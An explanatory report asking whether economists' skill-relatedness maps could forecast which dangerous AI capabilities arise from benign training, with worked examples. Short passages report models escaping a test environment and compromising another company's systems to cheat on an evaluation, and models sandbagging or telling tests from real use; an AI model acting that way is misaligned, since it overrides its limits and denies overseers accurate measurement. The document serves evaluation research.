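# Can maps of related job skills predict which dangerous AI capabilities arise from ordinary training?

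## What is being predicted, and why evaluators want a prediction

AI developers train general-purpose models mainly on work with commercial or scientific value, such as writing software, handling office documents and answering science questions. Training that does not aim to teach a dangerous skill is called benign training. It still improves some hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused them. A gain in an ability that the training did not target is called spillover. For example, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that their company, Anthropic, had not explicitly trained that model to exploit software flaws, and they attributed its skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

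Labour economists map which jobs a person can move into, which they estimate from records of past job switches and from the tasks that jobs share. A bookkeeper, for example, moves into payroll more easily than into nursing. The question is whether evaluators (the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities) can use a similar map, with models in place of workers, to predict which hazardous capabilities will increase after a given course of benign training.

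### How a model gets its abilities

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, two of which matter most for spillover. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text and other data to a neural network, which is a very large web of adjustable connections. A language model learns mostly by guessing the next fragment of a text. After a wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to make the right fragment more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

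Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on worked examples from a chosen field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task itself, and the training system rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. This automated method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

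According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The shift to post-training helps forecasters because developers choose particular kinds of work for it, whereas most pre-train on much the same broad range of internet data, which does little to set models apart. Developers tend to choose post-training work that a machine can mark. It remains unclear how far progress on such tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, calls this the central question. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

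Researchers measure such carry-over with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They test a model on task B, train it on task A, and test it on B again. The change in its score on B is the transfer from A to B, which can be positive, zero or negative. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports negative transfer between very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and machine translation. Fine-tuning on one generally made a model worse at the other. The decline was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components, and freezing those components during training recovered part of the lost performance. Tasks that share components can evidently still interfere with each other, so a shared skill does not guarantee that training on one task will improve the other.

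### Three routes to a hazardous capability

The most direct route to a capability is deliberate training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model built for cybersecurity analysis. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on two security analysis tests by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, but made it modestly worse at writing code. Nobody needs a map of related skills to predict this kind of gain, because the developer chose it.

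A hazardous capability can also rise as part of a general improvement. A larger model with more and better training tends to improve at law, chemistry, translation and breaking into computer networks together. Evaluators can track this improvement with a general capability index, a single score that summarises results on many benchmarks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using item response theory (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Mythos #3*). This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. If hazardous capabilities simply follow the index, a forecaster only needs to extend the trend line.

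The remaining possibility is specific spillover, in which training on one benign skill raises a related hazardous capability by more than the model's general improvement would explain. For example, practice at finding and fixing software faults might improve a model's ability to attack software more than an equal amount of practice at drafting contracts. A capability map, meaning a table or network that shows how closely benign work is related to hazardous capabilities, can add information only in this case.

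Real cases mix the routes. Carlini and colleagues credit one particular skill, code, and two broad ones, reasoning and autonomy, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Their explanation fits a general rise in capability and spillover from specific skills about equally well.

A map therefore has to beat a forecast made from general capability alone. Let *G* be a model's score on a general capability index, *H* its score on a test of one hazard, and *R* a number from the map that sums up how much related benign training the model has had. The simple forecast is

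*H* = *a* + *bG*,

where an analyst estimates *a* and *b* from earlier models. The map adds a term:

*H* = *a* + *bG* + *cR*,

with all three coefficients estimated afresh. The extra term earns its place if it brings the forecast closer to the measured *H* for models that played no part in the estimation. Consider two models with the same index score, one with heavy post-training on code and the other on contracts. The simple forecast gives both the same cyber score. The map gives the coder a higher one, and measurement can show whether it was right to.

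The standard is strict because models may improve at nearly everything from one generation to the next. If they do, a map that predicts only that cyber skill will rise after training on code will look accurate whether or not relatedness contributed to the rise.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, puts the assessment of both under one heading, but a model may have one without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm, while a model trying to be helpful may break rules. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated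 test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident involved both the capability to exploit an unknown vulnerability and the propensity to use it to cheat.

Propensities can also spill over from narrow training. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that bad behaviour carried over substantially from one subject domain to another when the type of task stayed the same, and much less when the type of task changed. This pattern is a poor basis for a map of skills, because the forecasts in question concern only capability, and a change in how a model behaves is poor evidence about what it has become able to do.

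This separation is harder to make in measurement. A test shows what a model can do only if the model tries, so a low score may mean inability or only a lack of effort. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

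### The hazards

Cyber attack covers finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and chaining such steps into an intrusion. Related benign skills include programming, debugging and running networks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to CSIS, danger has grown faster here than elsewhere because whole operations take place online, where a model can act directly, and because training favours skills that are easy to check, especially coding.

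In biology, the worry is that a model could help someone obtain, make or release a dangerous pathogen. Models can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The related benign work is ordinary life science, from reading papers to troubleshooting experiments. Producing a pathogen still requires materials, equipment and manual technique as well as a good protocol, so a map could at most forecast the knowledge a model could provide.

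Persuasion is a hazard when it changes people's beliefs or actions for harmful ends, as in a covert influence campaign. Sales, advertising, teaching and customer support all use similar skills. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world manipulative use exists but is not yet widespread. CSIS adds that political influence requires an audience, which fluent text does not supply. No program can grade a persuasive message the way it can grade code, so the kind of reinforcement learning that drives progress in programming applies less directly to persuasion.

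### Why evaluators want forecasts

Testing for hazards is slow and expensive, especially when it involves people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large study of how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear far more often. One laboratory trial that CSIS describes needed 153 participants. Evaluators cannot repeat such work for every hazard and every release, so they have to decide where to focus.

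Tests also take time to build, and models can become too capable for them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to hacking puzzles and then to simulations of multi-step attacks. A benchmark is saturated when many models score near the top, so that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they follow are also getting harder to measure. If evaluators had some warning of which dangerous capability would improve next, they could have a harder test ready before the model arrives.

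Tests also have limited coverage, because they can find only what their designers thought to look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' documents on managing severe risks, gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it mentions no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. Existing tests are also fragmented. *FUSE* (2026) describes the closest earlier work as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported in a form that cannot be combined into a single profile. Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low. A map could suggest places to look, but only among hazards already entered on it.

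Developers can predict a model's overall training error quite well before they train it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that individual capabilities are often hard to predict this way because they can appear abruptly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists among the organisation's aims better predictors of dangerous capabilities that could lead to loss of human control over AI.

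### The proposal and its nearest relatives

The proposal is to score how closely each kind of benign work relates to each hazardous capability, with the methods economists use to relate occupations and industries. An evaluator would combine those scores with a record of what a developer trained a model on to forecast which hazardous capabilities will increase more than the model's general capability implies.

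The approach rests on what economic geographers call the principle of relatedness. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes economies as "more likely to enter activities that are similar" to their existing specialities. Researchers calculate relatedness from records of what people and places already do. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied occupational relatedness to hazardous AI capabilities.

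Several related projects study AI's effect on work. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada, in *AI-OCI*, use language models to match over 19,000 occupational tasks with 338 AI capabilities. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures jobs' exposure to AI through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over sixty AI research tasks for tracking their automation. It argues that the descriptions in O\*NET, the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, are too broad. This is also a problem for a hazard map, because "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" could describe a web developer or an intruder.

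In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear during training. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point. In each, a particular internal circuit formed shortly before the model learned to continue repeated sequences, with a median lead of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The method requires knowing in advance both the ability and the circuit that precedes it. It forecasts when a known skill will appear, but does not predict which dangerous capability will arise from which harmless training task.

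The most similar work is the framework of Vaccaro and colleagues. Since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to plan a real attack, they propose safe stand-in tasks and a similarity score to show when a stand-in is good enough. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering its cognitive demands, subject knowledge, resources and risks. In their worked example, designing a protocol for a harmless protein scores 0.78 for similarity to planning the acquisition of dual-use biological materials, which gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid. The task ratings are hypothetical and the parameters behind the 88% are assumed, so the figure only illustrates the calculation. Their threshold for validity is also inconsistent. The main text suggests that a stand-in should explain a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains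 only about 6% of the variation.

Their framework links one test to another, whereas a capability map would link training to a test. They also argue that findings about how AI helps people with benign tasks do not carry over readily to malicious ones, where the aims are adversarial, the methods are hidden and the worst case matters more than the average user. This objection applies to both approaches.

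The choice of similarity measure matters. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) used an automatic score to measure how close in meaning the wording of training datasets was to that of evaluation tasks, and checked whether closer pairs showed larger gains. The correlation was 0.112, too weak to distinguish from chance. A map that only compared the text of job descriptions with descriptions of hazards could fail in the same way.

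## How economists measure which jobs share skills, and how well it predicts

Economists call two jobs or industries skill-related to the degree that they draw on the same skills. They cannot measure this directly, because they would need a complete list of the skills each job requires, with a weight for each skill (Neffke, Otto and Weyh, 2017, *Skill-relatedness matrices for Germany*). Instead, they rely on partial evidence from job switches, shared tasks, and which industries are found together in the same firms or places.

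### Counting job switches

The labour-flow measure is based on the idea that people who change jobs want to keep using what they have learned, so they mostly move to work that uses it. When far more people move between two industries than chance would produce, the industries probably need similar skills. Frank Neffke and Martin Henning developed the measure in 2013 to compare industries, and it works the same way for occupations.

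The calculation needs four counts from the same period. *F*ᵢⱼ is the number of people who switch from job *i* to job *j*, *F*ᵢ is the number who leave *i* for any other job, *F*ⱼ is the number who enter *j* from any other job, and *F* is the number of switches in the whole economy. If people who leave *i* chose their next job at random, in proportion to how many switchers each job takes in, the expected number of moves from *i* to *j* would be *F*ᵢ × *F*ⱼ / *F*. The measure is the ratio of observed to expected moves:

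*r* = *F*ᵢⱼ / (*F*ᵢ × *F*ⱼ / *F*).

Suppose 100,000 people switch occupations in a year (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 5,000 leave software development and 1,000 enter security analysis. Since 1% of all switchers enter security analysis, we would expect 1% of the departing developers, or 50 people, to do so by chance. If 400 do, *r* = 400/50 = 8.

The ratio is awkward to work with because it has no upper limit, so a few huge values can dominate any average. Researchers therefore rescale it:

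score = (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1).

The score is −1 when nobody makes the move and 0 when the flow is exactly what chance predicts, and it approaches +1 as the flow rises further above chance. The developers' ratio of 8 becomes 7/9, or 0.78. A flow eight times smaller than expected would score −0.78. The Swedish agency Tillväxtanalys (2021) describes matrices of the same kind for Sweden, in which a value close to 1 means a relatively large flow of workers. It suggests that firms could use them to find other industries with suitable recruits.

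Neffke and Henning originally estimated the expected flow with a regression on the industries' sizes, wages and growth rates instead of using the simple product of flows. In *Inter-industry labor flows*, a study of German social security records, Neffke, Otto and Weyh (2017) report that the two methods give nearly identical matrices.

The direction of a move matters more. In the same invented example, 2,000 people leave security analysis and 10,000 enter software development. By chance alone, 200 people would move from security into software. If only 100 do, *r* is 0.5 and the score is −0.33. Developers in this example often become security analysts, but the reverse move is rarer than chance would predict.

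Many studies average the two directions to get one number for each pair, but they do so at different points in the calculation. Neffke and colleagues rescale each direction and then average, as do O'Clery, Flaherty and Kinsella (2019) in *Modular structure in labour networks reveals skill basins*, which gives 0.22 in the example. Juhász, Elekes and colleagues (2024), in *Colocation of skill related suppliers*, average the two ratios and then rescale, which gives 0.62. The same workers therefore produce a weak link by the first method and a fairly strong one by the second, and neither number shows that they move mostly in one direction. Researchers who care about direction need a separate score for each direction, as in the published German matrices.

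The score is also unreliable when moves are rare. If only 0.1 moves are expected by chance between two tiny occupations and one person makes the move, *r* is 10 and the score is 0.82, higher than the score for the 400 developers. Juhász and colleagues found that 35% of the industry pairs they examined in Hungary had the lowest possible score, −1. Some of those pairs may share no skills, but others may be too small for anyone in the sample to have moved between them.

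Neffke and colleagues estimated how much of their map was noise. Scores from one year to the next rarely correlated at more than 0.5, although the skills that industries need can hardly change that fast. They concluded that noise made up 75% of the variation in one year's scores, which seems too high. Their model treats each year's score as a fixed true value plus an independent error. The correlation between two years then equals the share of the variation that comes from true values, so noise makes up about half. Averaging over nine years would reduce it to about a tenth. After correction for noise, the scores for the first and last years of the data correlated at 0.9 or more, which suggests that the underlying pattern changes slowly.

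The raw records also contain false job switches. When a company splits, merges or receives a new identification number, its staff all appear to change employers at once. The German team removed about 531,000 such moves a year.

### Do job switches really reveal skills?

In the German records, 73% of workers who changed jobs also changed industry, on the most detailed classification, but their destinations were far from random. On average, a set of industries with just 5% of total employment took in 51% of those who changed industry, compared with the 14% expected if they had moved at random.

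Skill is only one possible reason for this. People may also move to jobs that are nearby, that friends can recommend them for, or that suit their values. Neffke and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by comparing job moves of under 100 kilometres with longer ones, which would normally require moving house. They found nearly the same pattern in both, with a correlation of 0.87 after correction for noise. For the other two explanations, they rely on argument and earlier work. The contacts who help people find jobs are often former colleagues or classmates with similar skills, and Neffke and Henning had found a strong correlation between labour-flow scores and a survey of the skills that people use at work. This is decent evidence that skill is a large part of what the scores measure, though it does not rule out the other explanations.

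The map also depends on which workers' job moves are used to build it. Managers, salespeople, accountants, clerks and IT workers tended to move between the same industries, and the corrected correlations between their maps ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Cleaners and security guards followed a different pattern, and their maps correlated with those of the other groups at only 0.38 to 0.60.

### Comparing tasks

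A task-overlap measure needs no record of anyone changing jobs. The researcher describes each job by a list of ratings, one for each task or skill, and calculates how alike two lists are. O\*NET, the American job database, is the usual source of ratings. A common formula is the cosine, which multiplies the two jobs' ratings skill by skill, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors:

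cos(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (√Σₖ *a*ₖ² × √Σₖ *b*ₖ²),

where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two jobs' ratings for skill *k*. With ratings that are never negative, the result lies between 0, for jobs with nothing in common, and 1, for jobs that use skills in the same proportions.

In an invented example, three jobs are rated on programming, networks and persuasion, in that order. A software developer is rated (5, 3, 1), a security analyst (4, 5, 1) and a sales representative (1, 1, 5). The developer's cosine similarity is 0.94 with the analyst and 0.42 with the sales representative, a sensible gap. If we add ten skills that nearly every office job needs, such as reading and speaking, and rate all three jobs 4 on each, the similarities become 0.99 and 0.91. The ratings for the specialized skills haven't changed, but the generic skills now account for most of the similarity. The choice of skills and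 the weight given to common ones can therefore matter more than the formula.

The distance between two jobs can also measure the share of task-specific skill that a worker loses by moving between them. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in a draft of *How General is Human Capital?*, begin with a model of only two kinds of task, analytical and manual. Each occupation puts a weight β on analytical tasks and 1 − β on manual ones, and the logarithm of a worker's productivity is the weighted average of their abilities at the two. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their values of β, and a worker who changes occupation keeps a fraction of task-specific skill equal to one minus that distance. A worker who moves from an occupation with β = 0.75 to one with β = 0.5 keeps 75% of that skill, and one who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none.

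The measure combined a survey of 30,000 German employees, conducted at four points in time, with the job histories and wages of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. Baker and cook ranked as similar occupations. The most distant move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. Workers moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have if their old job had no influence on the new one, and moves to very different occupations became rarer as they gained experience.

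The wage results are more informative than the data on where people moved, because they show how people fared afterward. Workers who lost their jobs and found similar work lost 12% of their wages. For those who had to move to very distant occupations, the loss was almost three times as large. The draft attributes at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to task-specific skill, and the published version, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), attributes up to 52% of overall wage growth to it. Wages are an imperfect measure of skill, and people who end up in distant occupations may differ from those who find similar work. Even so, these results are about as close as the literature on jobs comes to measuring skill transfer.

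Task ratings avoid a circularity in labour flows. If jobs count as similar because people often switch between them, then the finding that people switch between similar jobs is true by definition. Ratings can also compare jobs that no recorded worker has moved between, including new and illegal occupations. But the survey designer decides which tasks count, and O'Clery and colleagues describe the similarity of two industries' occupations as a less precise guide to shared skills than labour flows.

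### Products that appear together, and skills that build on others

The best-known map in this field covers products. In 2007 César Hidalgo and colleagues introduced the product space, a network that links two products when the same countries tend to export both. A country counts as specialised in a product if the product's share of its exports is larger than the product's share of world exports, a condition known as revealed comparative advantage. The proximity of products *i* and *j* is

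φᵢⱼ = min{P(*i* | *j*), P(*j* | *i*)},

where P(*i* | *j*) is the proportion of countries specialised in *j* that are also specialised in *i*. If 40 countries specialise in cheese, 20 in wine and 16 in both (invented numbers again), then 80% of the wine exporters also export cheese, but only 40% of the cheese exporters export wine. The proximity is the smaller figure, 0.4. Taking the minimum keeps a very rare product from looking close to everything that its one or two exporters happen to sell.

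Products can appear together for reasons unrelated to shared skill. Li and Neffke (2023), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, give the example of ski resorts and hydroelectric power plants. No firm specialises in both, but they are often found in the same region, presumably because both need mountains.

Taking the minimum also discards a difference that may be informative. Hosseinioun and colleagues (2025) use this kind of asymmetry, with skills and occupations in place of products and countries. If almost every occupation that needs one skill also needs another, but not the other way round, the first skill probably depends on the second. Suppose that 90% of occupations that need network defence also need programming, while 30% of those that need programming need network defence. That would suggest that network defence depends on programming. They describe a structure in which specialised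 skills depend on broader ones in this way.

Relatedness then has a direction. Learning to program may teach someone much of what they need for network defence, while further training in network defence adds little to the programming they already know. Cosine similarity and product-space proximity cannot express this difference because they give each pair of skills a single number. But inferring direction from job requirements can also mislead, because an occupation may require two skills even if neither helps anyone learn the other. Most jobs that require surgery also require record-keeping, but record-keeping is not a foundation for surgery.

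### From pairs to a forecast

A forecast needs one more step, because a place or a person usually has many skills at once. Researchers combine the pairwise scores into relatedness density, the share of a target's total relatedness that comes from activities already mastered:

*d*ᵢᵣ = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ*v*ⱼᵣ / Σⱼ φᵢⱼ, with both sums over all activities *j* other than *i*.

Here *i* is the target activity, *r* is the place, φᵢⱼ is the relatedness of *i* to *j*, and *v*ⱼᵣ is 1 if the place already has activity *j* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a new industry has relatedness of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to four others, which sum to 2.0. If a city has the first and third of those four, its density for the new industry is (0.8 + 0.4)/2.0 = 0.6.

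Because density divides by the total, it doesn't show how strong the links are overall. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the density would still be 0.6, even though the new industry would have almost nothing in common with anything in the city. *The role of relatedness and strategic linkages between domestic and MNE sectors* (Landman, Ojanperä and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure called weighted closeness, which leaves out the division. In this example, it would fall from 1.2 to 0.12.

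Economists must adjust labour-flow scores before using them as weights, because some are negative and a share calculated with negative weights is meaningless. O'Clery and colleagues drop every link with a negative score. Neffke and colleagues rescale all the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a pair of industries that exchange exactly as many workers as chance predicts gets a weight of 0.5. With this second method, a city's many industries can add a good deal to the sum even if none of them has a special connection to the target.

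The value *v* can also be a quantity, such as the number of people who work in the industry. Li and Neffke put both versions of density into the same equations. The amount of related employment predicted the size of a city's industries and, in most comparisons, their growth. A count of the related industries present added little.

Density counts only a target's immediate neighbours on the map. O'Clery and colleagues use more of the network by imagining a walker who steps at random from industry to industry, following strong links more often than weak ones. The walker tends to get stuck in certain groups of industries, called "skill basins", within which workers circulate. In Irish tax records, the broadest division separated finance, software and public administration from manufacturing, construction, farming and retail, with few workers crossing between the two groups. Instead of density,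 O'Clery and colleagues add up employment only within the target's own basin, and this measure predicted employment growth, particularly in services.

### The forecasting record

In the German study, Neffke and colleagues calculated skill-relatedness from job switches between 1999 and 2002 and used it to predict how industries would fare in each region from 2003. They compared it with two other measures: whether two industries tend to be large in the same regions, and how much they buy from each other. A 10% rise in skill-related employment was associated with annual growth roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher. The other two measures had some predictive power by themselves because all three overlap heavily, but they added very little once the equation included skill-relatedness.

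The results for new industries were less consistent. When industries were finely divided, a 10% rise in skill-related employment raised the chance that an industry missing from a region would appear there by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With broader categories, the link was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

These equations are not quite forecasts, either, because they contain a separate term for every region and every industry, which absorbs how well each did over the years being studied. Li and Neffke point out that a forecaster would not have the information needed to estimate such terms.

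Li and Neffke's own test is stricter. They took employment in 415 industries in 927 American cities in 2011 and 2019 from a business register. They then tried 32,480 specifications, each combining different ways to measure an industry's presence, its relatedness to others and its density. For each specification, they fitted a linear equation to part of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times with different divisions. The equation included the overall size of the industry and of the city and, when predicting growth, the industry's starting size in that city. Density therefore had to improve on a reasonable simple forecast, much as a capability map would have to improve on a general capability index. As a control, they replaced the relatedness scores with random numbers.

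Among specifications, 88% predicted how many people an industry employed in a city better than the median random matrix did, and 78% predicted employment growth better. Half of random matrices would beat that median, so relatedness clearly carries information, but more than one specification in five predicted growth no better than the median random matrix.

The gains were modest. A standard measure of accuracy is R², the proportion of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Density raised it by only 2 to 3% in the median specification. In specifications at the 99th percentile, it raised R² by about 10% for employment levels and about 16% for growth. Those percentages are relative to a starting point that, for growth, was very low:

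| Specification | R² for employment levels | R² for employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| No density term | 0.666 | 0.060 |
| Best at predicting levels | 0.770 | 0.063 |
| Best at predicting growth | 0.710 | 0.076 |

The best of the 32,480 specifications accounted for 7.6% of the variation in growth, compared with 6.0% without a map. Part of its lead is probably due to luck, because Li and Neffke picked it from so many candidates.

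The specification that best predicted levels predicted growth poorly, and vice versa. Li and Neffke found that only 1 to 2% of specifications ranked in the top tenth on both tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, 1% would do so by chance. A researcher who tuned a map to describe current conditions therefore could not count on it to predict change.

The original product-space method, which measures relatedness using data on countries, ranked near the middle of the specifications at predicting growth. The same method using data on cities did better than about 93% of specifications on both tasks. That is reassuring about the basic method, but the held-out cases came from the same eight years as the cases used to fit the equations, and forecasting the following eight years would be harder. All the equations were also linear, so the results don't show whether a machine-learning model could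 predict better from the same data.

Li and Neffke also asked how useful the map would be to a city government trying to choose industries that will grow. They looked for growth spurts, in which an industry went from less than a quarter of its national share of employment in a city to more than its national share between 2011 and 2019. Of the industries that were much smaller than the map predicted, and so seemed most likely to grow, 3.36% had a growth spurt, compared with 2.68% of all industries. The map was better at identifying industries that would not have one, namely those already much larger than predicted, but this is partly automatic because a growth spurt, by definition, starts from a very small share.

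They suspect that an industry that fits a city well but is still small may face an obstacle the map does not include, such as poor infrastructure or a lack of entrepreneurs. They therefore recommend using relatedness to find these anomalies and then looking for what explains them. The evidence supports this more modest use better than it supports forecasting.

### Does relatedness predict because of shared skills?

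The maps that predict best reflect skills less clearly than some others do. Li and Neffke measured the skill similarity of two industries by the occupations that both employ in unusually large numbers. Pairs whose similarity was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between pairs, appeared together about seven times as often in the same workplace and more than twice as often in the same firm, but only 4% more often in the same city. Yet relatedness measured from cities was among the best predictors, and it contained information that the workplace and firm measures lacked.

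Density also had predictive power in mining, fishing and public services, where natural resources or government decisions largely determine location. Some of its success must therefore come from geography, policy or other shared causes. This may not matter to a city planner, but it matters to anyone applying the method in a setting without physical geography or regional governments, because only the skill-based part of the relationship could hold there.

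Skill-relatedness may also fail to predict how well a company performs in a business, even if shared skills may help it enter. Farjoun (1998), in *The Independent and Joint Effects of the Skill and Physical Bases*, studied 158 large manufacturing companies that had expanded into several lines of business. Companies whose businesses shared skills did not perform significantly better financially, and neither did those whose businesses were related in physical terms. The study found an effect only when it combined the two kinds of relatedness.

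Places sometimes take up activities far from their existing strengths, which economists call unrelated diversification. Landman and colleagues describe such leaps as rare, so a map that predicts only related activities will be right most of the time but miss the surprising cases. Missing them matters little to a company choosing its next product, but they could be the cases a forecaster of rare and severe harms most needs to predict.

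Their own study of Ireland shows that relatedness can even predict a lower chance of entering an industry. It used data on state-supported firms between 2006 and 2019 to examine when Irish-owned firms entered an industry that was new to them in a region. Entry was more likely if related local industries already included both Irish and foreign-owned firms, but less likely if they contained only foreign multinationals. The researchers attribute this to a gap in technology and know-how that was too wide for domestic firms to make use of the skills nearby. The pattern changed in 2017 and 2018, when the Irish government spent heavily to help firms diversify before Brexit, and domestic firms began to enter industries that had until then belonged to the multinationals.

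## Turning a map of jobs into a forecast about an AI model

There is no standard way to apply the economists' maps to an AI model, so the procedure below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### Building the forecast

The evaluator first assigns the model's training tasks to occupations. For example, fixing a fault in a web application belongs to software development, and configuring a firewall belongs to network administration. A task's wording does not always identify its occupation. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used language models to score the tasks in the O\*NET job database, and gave the language models each task with its job title because drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary but high-stakes for a chief executive.

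Next, the evaluator tests the model on each kind of benign work before and after training. The difference for occupation *j* is the gain, *g*ⱼ. The evaluator then picks a lawful job to stand in for each hazard *h* and looks up its relatedness to every benign occupation, φₕⱼ. The forecast is

predicted gain in *h* = *c* × Σⱼ φₕⱼ*g*ⱼ.

The sum weights each benign gain by its relatedness to the hazard and serves as *R*, the term that a map adds to a forecast from general capability. The coefficient *c*, which the evaluator has to estimate from earlier models, converts the sum into points on the hazard test.

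Suppose a company trains a model mainly on coding and writing, with these results:

| Benign occupation | Gain in test score | Relatedness to penetration tester | Relatedness to microbiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Network administrator | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Technical writer | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Statistician | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory technician | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

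A penetration tester breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission. The weighted sum for this job is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.2. For the microbiologist it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. If *c* is the same for both hazards, the training should raise the cyber score about three times as much as the biology score. An equal *c* is a strong assumption, because a point on one test may not mean the same as a point on the other.

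If an evaluator knows which jobs a model does well but not how much it has improved, they can use relatedness density instead. Suppose this model is strong at software development and technical writing and weak at the other jobs. Its density for penetration testing is (0.8 + 0.2)/1.6 = 0.63, and its density for microbiology is (0.1 + 0.3)/1.7 = 0.24.

Density depends heavily on which occupations are in the table. An evaluator might leave out the statistician and the laboratory technician because the company has no training data for them. The microbiologist's total relatedness would then fall to 0.4, all of it from jobs that the model does well, and the density would jump to 1.0, making biology look like the more urgent hazard. The weighted sum would change much less, from 3.5 to 2.5, but it depends on how finely the table divides occupations. If the table split software developers into two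 groups, each with a gain of 10 and a relatedness of 0.8, the sum for penetration testing would rise by 8 even though the model had not changed.

The relatedness scores should be for moves from benign work to the hazard, not an average of both directions. Even then, the formula cannot predict negative transfer, where practice at one job harms performance at another. A low score means only that two jobs have little in common or that few people move between them.

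The benign gains have to be real, and they should exceed what the model's general improvement would explain. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that scores in different domains may rise together because of one underlying ability, or because developers work on every domain at once. The gains are also hard to measure. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) tested four models on 263 tasks covering all 35 O\*NET skills. Its automatic scoring rewarded completeness and depth, which favoured long answers. As a result, the models averaged 61.0 on hard tasks and 53.2 on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve acknowledge is an artefact. With this scoring, a model that merely became wordier would appear to improve in most jobs, and the formula would forecast dangerous capabilities from those false gains.

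### Choosing lawful stand-ins

Employment records have no category for computer criminals or makers of biological weapons, so the forecast must represent each hazard with a lawful job that has similar tasks. Penetration testing is a good match for cyber attack because testers and criminals look for the same flaws and use many of the same tools. But a criminal must also profit from the intrusion and avoid arrest, which is not part of a tester's job. The match may be worse in labour-flow data, where a small occupation like this often shares a code with other computing jobs.

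The microbiologist is a weaker stand-in because many microbiologists spend their time on routine tests of food, water or patients' samples, which have little to do with making a pathogen more dangerous. An evaluator could divide the hazard into broad stages, such as reading the literature, planning experiments and solving problems in the laboratory, and choose a separate job for each.

For persuasion, the obvious occupations to consider are sales and public relations. A salesperson usually deals with one customer at a time and soon learns whether the pitch worked. A public relations worker shapes messages for a large audience, which is closer to a covert influence campaign, but seldom finds out which message changed anyone's mind. O\*NET also rates persuasion and negotiation as separate skills, so an evaluator could start with the occupations that need them most.

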